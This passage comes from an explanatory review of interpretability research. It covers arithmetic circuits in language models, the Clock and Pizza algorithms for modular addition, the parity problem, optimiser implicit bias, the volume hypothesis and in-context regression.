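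The two accounts do differ on how the parts work together. In a bag of heuristics, the rules apply in no set order, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a sequence with an intermediate result, the helix for the sum. Their swapping experiments are good evidence that this intermediate result exists. But they couldn't isolate the addition itself, and many small rules might carry it out. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other models, although Llama was by far the most accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the trigonometric method may be one of several that a model uses at once.

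A commercial model seems similar. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their company, Anthropic. According to a reader's review of the paper, Haiku adds with heuristics and features that act like entries in a lookup table. One such feature becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers ending in 5. This is correct for 36 + 59 and every other such pair, but it determines only the last digit.

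An algorithm can include looking up memorised answers. Children who add in columns memorise the sums of single digits, and carrying lets them use those sums to add numbers of any length. Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Kantamneni and Tegmark found a step like carrying, but they studied only numbers that fit in one token, where a model may not need it. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The models in these studies are also small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may use other methods.

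### A shortcut that the tests missed

A network can also learn a real algorithm for one task and reuse it as a shortcut for another. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) studied networks that work on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links of various lengths. The task was to find the shortest distance from a starting point to each of the other points.

The textbook Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest distances in repeated steps. It sets the distance of the starting point to 0 and all others to a large number, here 1,000. At each step, for every point, it adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the link between them and keeps the smallest total. The study used a two-layer network in which each layer takes a minimum over neighbours, so it could carry out two steps.

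A neural network trained on a few graphs of up to 6 points, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, generalised well to graphs of up to 200 points. Of its 18,240 connections, 10 were enough to carry out the Bellman-Ford algorithm, and these 10 alone did slightly better than the whole network. Removing them raised the test error from 0.06 to about 22,000. The network learned a general algorithm by any reasonable standard, although its designers had made the algorithm easier to find by building the minimum operation into the network's layout.

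He, Jenne and colleagues then trained a network on a second task alongside the first, deciding whether a given point could be reached from the start. The intended method was breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start and marks every point it reaches. The network answered every reachability question in the test correctly, but without doing a separate search. It multiplied its internal value for the shortest distance by −0.2927 and added 2.6463. The result is positive, meaning "reachable", if the internal value is below about 9.

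The idea is sensible, and a programmer might also compute the distances first and call a point reachable if its distance had dropped below 1,000. The weakness is the fixed cutoff near 9, which would probably misclassify a point that is reachable only over very long links. The large test set contained no case that exposed this, so the researchers learned of the shortcut only by reading the weights.

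### A short program that training misses

Parity is a counterexample to the idea that training favours the simplest program that fits the data, because training can do badly on it even though a very short program computes it. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label depends on ten positions that the network isn't told. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Someone who knew the positions could write the program in one line, and nine two-input XOR gates are enough to compute it.

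In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, BLOOM-75M, on 100,000 labelled examples of this kind of task. The model learned every training example, but its accuracy on new strings stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with two secret positions:

| First bit | Second bit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
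| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The label is 1 half the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1, so the first bit alone gives no information about the label, and neither does the second. With ten secret positions, even nine of those bits together give no information. Gradient descent depends on small improvements, but here a partly correct answer predicts the label no better than guessing.

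The size of the problem can be estimated. Write the label y as +1 or −1, let h be the network's output, and let g be the rate at which h changes with a particular weight. For squared error, the gradient for that weight is

2 × average of (h − y)·g

Only the average of y·g depends on the secret positions. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and any two choices give labellings that agree on exactly half of all strings. Different labellings are therefore uncorrelated, so if g has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all the possible labellings add up to at most 1. A typical correlation is then no larger than one divided by the square root of 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 0.00000024.

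Averaging over 100,000 random examples gives a random error of about 0.003. At the start of training, this error is some 13,000 times larger than the part of the gradient that points towards the right positions, so it hides that part. The network can still reduce its training error by memorising the examples.

Singhal and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed by training that uses new examples at every step and rounds each gradient value to b bits. The bound grows as √N/2^b, where N is the number of possible choices of positions. For this task √N is about 4.2 million, but with 16-bit gradients the formula gives only about 60. The theorem therefore doesn't by itself explain why training failed with 100,000 examples, and it doesn't cover training that reuses examples.

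The data contain the answer. A person can find it by treating each string as an equation with 100 unknowns, one for each position, and solving the equations by elimination, which normally takes a little over 100 examples. So training doesn't favour short programs in general, and the program-synthesis thesis must at least be restricted to programs that small improvements can lead to.

Singhal and colleagues trained networks on strings of length 10. The networks were often accurate at that length, but their accuracy fell towards 50% as the strings grew to length 100. The direct-fit view predicts this pattern.

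Singhal and colleagues then searched for a program directly. They showed 100 labelled examples to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, which proposed up to five Python programs. They ran each program on another 100 examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. With these 200 examples, the method reached 100% accuracy on 100-bit parity and on recognising palindromes and prime numbers. It was 80.6% accurate at deciding whether a number plus 47 was prime. On labels from SHA-256, a function that cryptographers designed to have no visible pattern, it did no better than guessing.

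The comparison with BLOOM-75M is uneven because GPT-5 is far larger and its training data almost certainly included parity and tests for prime numbers. On five ordinary data tables, including one for predicting people's income, the program search did about as well as standard methods. Gradient descent also helped to find these programs, since OpenAI used it to train GPT-5, but that training used a large body of text and code, not the labelled strings.

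## Does the same task always produce the same algorithm?

The same task does not always produce the same algorithm, but researchers disagree about how different the algorithms are and what should count as the same one. Reverse-engineering a network takes a lot of work, so many researchers hope that networks trained on similar data develop similar internal structures. They call this idea the universality hypothesis. If it is true, an explanation of one network helps to explain others; otherwise, researchers may have to start again with each one.

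The main test case is again modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. One, which they named the Clock, is the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues had found. The other, which they named the Pizza, was new.

### Adding with a midpoint

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The Clock then adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplication. The Pizza finds the point halfway between them, which requires only averaging their coordinates.

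Suppose the numbers 0 to 11 are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, starting with 0 at 0 degrees. The numbers 1 and 3 sit at 30 and 90 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. 0 and 4 have the same sum, and their midpoint lies in the same direction, half of the way out. 6 and 10 also give 4 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 240 degrees. All pairs that give 4 have midpoints on one straight line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line is nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, with two opposite slices for each answer.

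With w = 2πk/p as before, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The first part gives the distance from the centre, with a minus sign if the midpoint is on the far side. The second part gives a direction at half the angle of the answer. To get the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore the sign. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a network can compute them easily as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues traced this step to the weights in one network without attention, where the combined output of the 44 units for one circle closely matched a cosine of twice the angle.

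The score for a candidate answer c is then

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The Pizza's extra factor shrinks every score when a and b are far apart on the circle, and to zero when they are opposite. On the circle of twelve, 5 and 11 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza can't distinguish them, although the answers are different (4 and 10).

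On a circle of 59 numbers, some pairs are nearly opposite, but none are exactly opposite. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely used three main circles, with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that are 26 apart, the extra factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but it is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so the network can get the answer from the other two circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept all three. Adding three weaker circles, which place nearly opposite pairs from a main circle next to each other, raised it to 100%. A Clock network reached 100% with three circles.

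### Telling the two apart

The Clock network used ordinary attention, which computes how much each token contributes. Zhong and colleagues fixed the Pizza network's attention so that both tokens always contributed equally.

"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two gradients: how a score changes when the position of *a* moves slightly, and how it changes when the position of *b* does. The Clock multiplies the two positions, so the effect of moving one depends on the other, and the gradients generally differ. The Pizza adds the positions first, so the gradients match. The average similarity of the gradients was 99.37% in the Pizza network and 33.36% in the Clock network.

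Another measure, distance irrelevance, tests for the extra factor. For each difference a − b, it measures how much the correct answers' scores vary among pairs with that difference. It then averages these variations and divides the result by the variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the scores depend mostly on the difference, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

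Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the Pizza network's scores, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula fits this well because the two formulas share a factor. A fairly high figure is therefore weak evidence for either algorithm unless someone has also tried the other.

The gradient result for the Pizza network is less impressive than it looks because the network's layout almost guarantees similar gradients. Fixed attention adds the two positions together before the MLP, except for a connection that passes the second one on separately. Zhong and colleagues also proved that any symmetric sum of simple waves in a and b contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2), so they defined the Pizza by the pattern in its scores, whichever circuit produces it.

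They then trained many networks whose attention ranged from fully fixed to fully ordinary and whose widths (the number of values that represent each token) ranged from 32 to 512. Networks with attention closer to ordinary mostly became Clocks and the others mostly became Pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary to become Clocks. After several tries at a width of 1,024, they found a network with fully ordinary attention that met their definition of a Pizza.

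Many of the networks fitted neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others the numbers formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. These networks are further evidence that the same task can produce different algorithms, although we can't tell from the shapes alone how different the algorithms are.

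### One template for both

McCracken and colleagues argued in May 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out the same abstract algorithm, which the researchers call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. There is exactly one match because 91 is 7 × 13 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

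The number 59 is prime, so it has no smaller factors from which to form cosets. McCracken and colleagues replace each coset with an approximate coset, a set of numbers that sit close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 17, numbers 7 apart are neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119 places is two full turns plus one place. The numbers nearest to 10 on that circle are 55, 3, 17 and 24. At frequency 3, neighbours are 20 apart, so the nearest are 29, 49, 30 and 50. If one group of units responds to answers near 10 on the first circle, and another to answers near 10 on the second, 10 is the only number in both sets. In a real network, a unit's response fades gradually with distance around the circle, and the network adds up the responses.

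To test this, McCracken and colleagues replaced the units of trained networks with waves fitted to them. Networks trained under a wide range of settings stayed accurate. Later layers of transformers needed a more complicated kind of wave than the first layer. Networks trained modulo 66, which has smaller factors, tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets. This last result is some of the better evidence that the comparison with the theorem is more than a metaphor.

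However, the template is very broad. In their proof, McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit with a wave-shaped response satisfies the theorem about approximate cosets. So their account mostly claims that units have wave-shaped responses and that the network combines a few frequencies. This rules out a table of memorised sums, but it leaves open how the network gets from a and b to the answer. They also place the shared solution at Marr's top level, which concerns what a system computes, but any two networks that add correctly already agree at that level. The template probably belongs somewhat lower, because it contains steps.

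At this stage they still accepted that Clock and Pizza circuits could be very different. They compared the circuits to two versions of breadth-first search that store their data differently.

### The same disc in both

Some of the same researchers followed up in December 2025 with *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the totals that the MLP units receive before applying their ReLUs. For each group of units with the same frequency, they plotted every pair of inputs as a point. In both networks, the points filled a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. If attention had already added the angles in the Clock network, as Zhong and colleagues described, its points should have lain on a circle.

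Their explanation starts from the total that a typical unit receives:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are shifts that training sets separately for each unit. If they are equal, the total can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. At that frequency, the units receive only these two numbers about a and b, however many units there are. If the shifts differ, the units together keep four numbers, the coordinates of a and b. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and they can't form a circle in either case.

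To find out which case occurs in practice, the researchers trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs each unit responded to most strongly. With both fixed and ordinary attention, these inputs were mostly on or near the line a = b, which indicates nearly equal shifts. The two kinds of attention differed by only 0.03 on a statistical measure of the difference between such patterns. Each differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from a design that places the coordinates of a and b side by side instead of adding them. That design produced the torus.

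This is strong evidence against the original account of the Clock, in which attention does the multiplication. The scoring rule that Nanda and colleagues found doesn't depend on that account, because the MLP can do the multiplication instead.

The shared disc is weaker evidence that the networks are the same in every respect that matters. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the gradient measure on their own networks, they found a difference between fixed and ordinary attention that they label very strong, although the two groups overlapped. Some units in networks with ordinary attention also responded partly to a + b directly, as the Clock predicts. The disc also doesn't by itself explain why removing circles made one of the original networks, but not the other, lose accuracy at particular differences. It seems most likely that ordinary attention adds a little of the Clock to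 what is mostly a Pizza.

Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and other researchers have not settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, from June 2026, presents the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms but also credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying them.

### The same dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement arose over networks that combine reorderings of a list. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that these networks represent each of the two reorderings as a matrix, multiply the matrices, and compare the result with each candidate answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock would be one example of this general method.

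According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues later disagreed, finding circuits based on cosets instead. One coset, for example, is the set of all reorderings that move the first item to the third place. Suppose one reordering moves item 1 to place 4, and the next moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2. Together they move item 1 to place 2, which only 24 of the 120 reorderings of five items do. A few more facts of this kind identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

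McCracken and colleagues note that exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones, and conjecture that networks trained on any operation of this kind use one or the other. So far they have connected two extreme cases, addition and permutations, and they say the operations in between are untested. Because they are a party to the dispute, their account of it needs checking against the original papers.

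### How similar is similar enough?

Much of the argument is about the level of detail at which researchers compare networks. The wave-based networks described so far all combine several frequencies. At the next level of detail, some have a disc and others a torus. At a finer level still, two networks with the same kind of disc can use different frequencies or spread the computation over different numbers of units.

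These lower-level differences can have practical effects, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to predict how damage will affect a network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and found the same wave-based algorithm in each network that grokked. By changing how training adjusts the units, they could spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 or about 254 of the 256 units in a layer. The networks that used more units coped better with random deletions. Those that used fewer could withstand the deliberate pruning of more units, and they learned subtraction about twice as fast.

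Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, formally define two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The definition depends on a chosen level of detail, and they argue that defining equivalence without one leads to absurd results. This seems right, and it means we can't say whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same until we choose a level.

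They also developed a test that doesn't require writing the explanations down. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, and measures how well a linear formula converts one network's internal values into another's. The score is close to 1 if a network's own variants are no more similar to it than the other network is, and close to 0 if they are clearly more similar.

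Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. Four of their six solutions sort the numbers first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Variants of the same solution scored high when compared with one another, while a sorting solution and a counting solution scored only 0.01. Different sorting solutions scored 0.43 on average, so two algorithms can be partly the same.

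They have not applied the test to the Clock and the Pizza. It would probably rate two discs with the same frequencies as very similar, at least at that layer. A disc and a torus should match less well, because a linear formula can turn the torus into the disc by adding the coordinates of a to those of b, but cannot recover the four coordinates from the two sums.

### Carrying an explanation to another network

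If two networks share only the template, a researcher who understands one knows where to start with the other. A Fourier transform should reveal a few frequencies, and removing them should destroy the network's accuracy. The template doesn't predict which pairs of numbers the network is most likely to get wrong. For that, the researcher also needs to know that the second network uses midpoints and which frequencies it has learned. The formula then shows that the nearly opposite pairs are the most error-prone. To predict the effect of deleting a particular unit, the researcher has to study that network's weights.

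The results for language models are mixed. Sun and Toneva tested models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that OpenAI's GPT-2 models solve this task with one circuit and the Pythia models with another. The results broadly matched this, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights counted as equivalent, so an explanation of the small one should hold for the large one on this task. This saves less work than it seems to, because Sun and Toneva chose which parts of each model they could alter based on the earlier studies, which had already located the circuit in the large model.

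It is harder to extend an explanation of a small arithmetic network to a language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on Llama-3.1-8B, which adds months, weekdays and hours with the same 28 base-10 units that it uses for ordinary numbers. A small network trained only to add months would probably learn circles suited to the number 12, whereas Llama seems to reuse its decimal addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined a question about the time four hours after 18:00 and found that the units with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 responded strongly and pointed towards 22. A researcher who expected periods of 12 or 24 because the task involves a clock would have been wrong, although looking for waves would still have been a good start.

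## Is it the optimiser, the architecture or the data that decides?

The optimiser, the architecture and the data all affect what a network learns, and researchers disagree about which matters most. Most of their evidence is about how accurate trained networks are on new inputs, and much less is about which algorithm a network has learned. A model with only two weights is enough to show how each of the three can determine what is learned.

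### One equation with endless solutions

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 5, so the model fits it perfectly whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all satisfy this equation, and so does every other point on the straight line through them. The training objective, the squared error, is zero all along this line.

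The gradient of the squared error is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2), which always lies along (1, 2). Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves straight along (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2), where the error is zero. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each part of the gradient, and changes both weights by the same small amount, moves along (1, 1) and stops at (5/3, 5/3), where the error is also zero. Given new inputs 2 and 1, the first model predicts 4 and the second predicts 5.

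Adam also ends at (5/3, 5/3). The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, but Adam divides each by its own typical size, so the factor of two cancels.

Researchers call this implicit bias. The objective doesn't depend on the size of the weights, yet gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights (5, against 5.56 for the sign method's solution). The sign method finds the solution whose largest weight is smallest (1.67, against 2). The starting point matters too, since gradient descent from (3, 0) stops at (3.4, 0.8).

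The architecture or the data can also determine which weights training finds. If the programmer gives both inputs one shared weight, only (5/3, 5/3) fits, and both optimisers reach it. If the training data include a second example with inputs 1 and 1 and output 3, only (1, 2) fits. Neural networks often have many more weights than training examples, and then a great many weight settings fit, so the architecture and the data don't determine which one training finds.

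### Different optimisers, different networks

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has judged optimisers mostly by their speed and neglected their effect on the solution. The architecture limits which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser limits which of these training can reach. For example, recurrent networks can in theory carry out any computation, but the gradient may shrink to almost nothing on the way to some solutions, so that training stalls before reaching them.

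Their experiments compare SGD and AdamW with a third optimiser, Shampoo. Like AdamW, it rescales the gradient, but it also accounts for how changing one weight alters the gradients of others. The researchers trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using three versions one after the other. Each version applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. All three optimisers started from the same weights. The researchers tuned each optimiser separately, and they used the test error to decide when to stop training on each version.

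At the end of training, the networks trained with Shampoo were the most accurate on average across the three versions. The researchers attribute this to less forgetting, because early stopping had given every optimiser a fair chance to learn each version in turn. In a network with 100 hidden units, the units' values also occupied fewer dimensions across the images with Shampoo.

The proposed explanation is that SGD adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed, overshoots, and then corrects. These wasted movements spread what the network has learned over more dimensions than it needs, so later training disturbs more of it.

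In a second test, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it also lost accuracy on the earlier pairs but kept some, and its internal values for different digits were less alike than with Adam. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help.

These results are useful because they show that the networks differ internally as well as in their scores. But Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution. The networks are small, and nobody worked out what algorithms they contained. The experiments also don't compare the effect of the optimiser with the effects of the architecture and the data.

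### Networks with random weights

According to the volume hypothesis, the architecture matters most. The hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of weight space than those that don't. If this is true, nearly any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises well.

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis under this name, tested it with a method they called guess and check. They drew all of a network's weights at random, and repeated this until the network classified every training example correctly. They reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD.

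Nobody could build a useful model by guess and check, drawing random weights until the network fits the data. A classifier that guesses between two classes gets 16 training examples right about once in 65,536 tries, and every further example halves its chances. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that randomly drawn weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, about once in 10^360,000,000 draws. Guess and check is still a useful comparison, because it shows what happens when a network fits the data without any help from the gradient.

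Scherlis and Belrose also separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a milder one. In the strong version, the chance that training ends at a given weight setting depends only on that setting's loss and on how likely it was to come up in a random draw. They think this is probably false for real networks. In the milder version, training ends in each whole region of low loss about as often as the region's volume would suggest. They find this version reasonable, and it fits their measurements, in which the regions around networks that generalised badly were smaller.

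The usual explanation for why good solutions take up more room is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to represent simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for this bias in untrained networks. They gave random weights to networks with two inputs and one output, ran them on a grid of points, and drew the outputs as a picture. A simple function gives a smooth picture, and a complex one looks more like static. They measured complexity in three ways, including how well the outputs could be compressed, and the measures largely agreed.

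Nearly all random networks with ReLUs represented simple functions, however many layers they had and however large their weights were. Networks with other activation functions, such as sine waves, represented much more complex functions when they had more layers or larger weights. Two common components made the functions simpler: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard range. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, made the functions more complex. The number of units per layer had no effect.

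So simplicity bias comes from particular design choices, not from neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues built an architecture without it, using sine waves of all frequencies in equal measure. This architecture was trainable by gradient descent but practically useless. They reproduced Chiang's results with a different loss, but could not do so with this architecture.

They then trained networks on a task whose label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of whole numbers by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label flips more often as the sum rises. ReLU networks learned only the version with 10. They could fit the training data for the other two perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers multiplied the input to the activation function by a suitable constant. ReLU networks did learn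 modular addition in the grokking experiments, but those networks looked each number up in a learned table, so training could first arrange the numbers on circles.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, provide mathematical support for the architectural view. Suppose a small ReLU network, w units wide and d layers deep, can produce the correct outputs. Take a larger one, W wide and D deep, and draw its weights uniformly at random from all the settings within some range that fit n training examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the larger network is noticeably wrong is then at most about

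wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. If the small network is 10 wide and 2 deep and the large one is 100 wide and 10 deep, wdWD is 20,000. The large network has some 90,000 weights between its layers, so the bound can become useful with fewer examples than weights, although the omitted factors raise the number needed.

The proof counts the ways of embedding the small network in the large one. In each layer, 10 units copy the small network. The other 90 are silent, because each receives a negative constant large enough to make its ReLU output zero. Of the 10,000 weights leading into the layer, the 100 between copying units must stay close to the small network's weights, and the 900 from copying units to silent ones must stay near zero. The remaining 9,000 come from silent units and can take any value, because they are multiplied by zero. Each solution in the small network therefore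 corresponds to an enormous volume of solutions in the large one.

Bad solutions that fit the training data take up less volume as the data grow. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 90% chance of getting one random training example right, but only about a 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ chance of getting 1,000 right. With enough data, the hidden copies take up more volume than the networks that fit by luck.

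Madhow and Wang say the main limitation of their work is its unrealistic learning rule, since nobody trains networks by drawing uniformly from all the weights that fit the training data. Their theorem shows that networks can generalise without help from an optimiser, but not how much real optimisers add.

### Where random weights fall short

Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that Chiang's comparison put SGD at a disadvantage. They repeated it with a small image classifier and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, producing 2,000 networks with each method. With starting weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, as in Chiang's experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed the same.

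Large starting weights produce large outputs. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, these large outputs make the loss and its gradient tiny, so SGD practically stops. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training made nearly all of them more accurate on new images. So SGD moved from typical solutions to better ones, which is hard to reconcile with the volume hypothesis, at least for so little training data.

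Making the networks wider helped SGD and did almost nothing for guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth does harm when there is plenty of data. They could use at most 32 training images, because the computation needed for guessing rises so quickly with each added image.

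Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved results of this kind in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* for a simpler problem, recovering a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. In their experiments the table had 25 entries, and the model got 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The true table had rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The model builds its table by multiplying matrices, which correspond to a network's layers.

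As the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the measurements. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so matching the measured sums gives no information about the rest. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent succeeds in at least one such case, with two matrices and no activation function. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that a network can need gradient descent to generalise.

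Greater depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so random draws already have the structure of the true table, and the chance that guess and check generalises badly falls in proportion to one divided by the depth. This proof covers only models without activation functions, and it works because the true table happens to have rank one. Deeper random networks did worse in Peleg and Hein's image tasks. Generalisation seems to depend on whether the functions an architecture typically represents resemble the one to be learned, as Teney and colleagues also conclude.

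The result on width doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang's theorem. Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed while the width grows without limit. Madhow and Wang's bound grows with the width, so for a fixed amount of data it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough. The result on width also doesn't cover ReLUs.

### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, propose that the two sides disagree because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples. A group that supported the hypothesis, using methods from molecular simulation, used far more. Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

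Guess and check is infeasible with 600 images in ten classes, so the researchers estimated what it would produce. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which gave their smallest network 2^75,958 possible settings. They then ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and estimates what proportion of settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The higher the estimate for a combination, the less often the walk accepts a move to it. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions. Guess and check would nearly always produce the test accuracy that is most common among settings that fit every training image. The longest run took 645 hours.

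For the base network on MNIST, the test accuracies in per cent were:

| Training images | Random weights | SGD (small batches) | Gradient descent (all images at once) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |

SGD's advantage over random weights fell from 27.4 points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow.

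The trend is real, but this example overstates it, because its gap shrank the most of the twelve comparisons (three networks, two datasets and two ways of training). When the same network was trained on all images at once, its advantage fell only from 30.2 points to 13.5. All twelve gaps were smaller at 600 images than at 30, but four grew between 300 and 600. Both ways of training used Adam, so neither is plain gradient descent.

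Part of the narrowing is also inevitable, because two accuracies that both approach 100% can't stay 30 points apart. Comparing the ratio of errors avoids this problem. With 30 images, random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on all images at once, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. Against SGD with small batches, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. So whether the optimiser's advantage is shrinking depends on how it is measured.

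Pakman and colleagues point out that they didn't set out to model large-scale training, and that networks with weights of +1 and −1 differ from ordinary ones. Even 600 images are only 1% of MNIST's training set. Their reconciliation is plausible, but nobody has shown that the gap keeps shrinking until it disappears.

They also doubt that the volume hypothesis explains much by itself. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the inputs it is later given, so saying that good solutions are common partly restates what the hypothesis is supposed to explain. They think simplicity bias is more basic and that large volume follows from it.

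### Changing the procedure by changing the data

In the studies so far, more data mainly affected how well networks performed. In an experiment that Allan Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023, the variety of the training data changed what a network did. They trained transformers on many small regression tasks, each with its own hidden coefficients. Each prompt contained several inputs with noisy outputs from one task, followed by a new input. The network had to predict the missing output from these examples, without any change to its weights.

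There are two good ways to predict an output from the examples in a prompt, and a case with a single coefficient shows how they differ. Suppose the training tasks were only y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt shows that input 1 gives 3 and input 2 gives 6. The first method picks the training task that best fits the examples, y = 3x, and predicts 9 for an input of 3. The second method, ridge regression, estimates the coefficient from the examples alone and pulls it slightly towards zero to allow for noise. One version divides the sum of the products of inputs and outputs, 15, by the sum of the squared inputs plus 0.25, or 5.25, which gives a coefficient of 2.86 and a prediction of 8.57. The first method is better for a task seen in training.

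If the prompt comes from the unfamiliar task y = −2x, the examples pair 1 with −2 and 2 with −4. The first method chooses y = x as the closest known task and predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression gives a coefficient of −1.90 and predicts −5.71, close to the correct −6.

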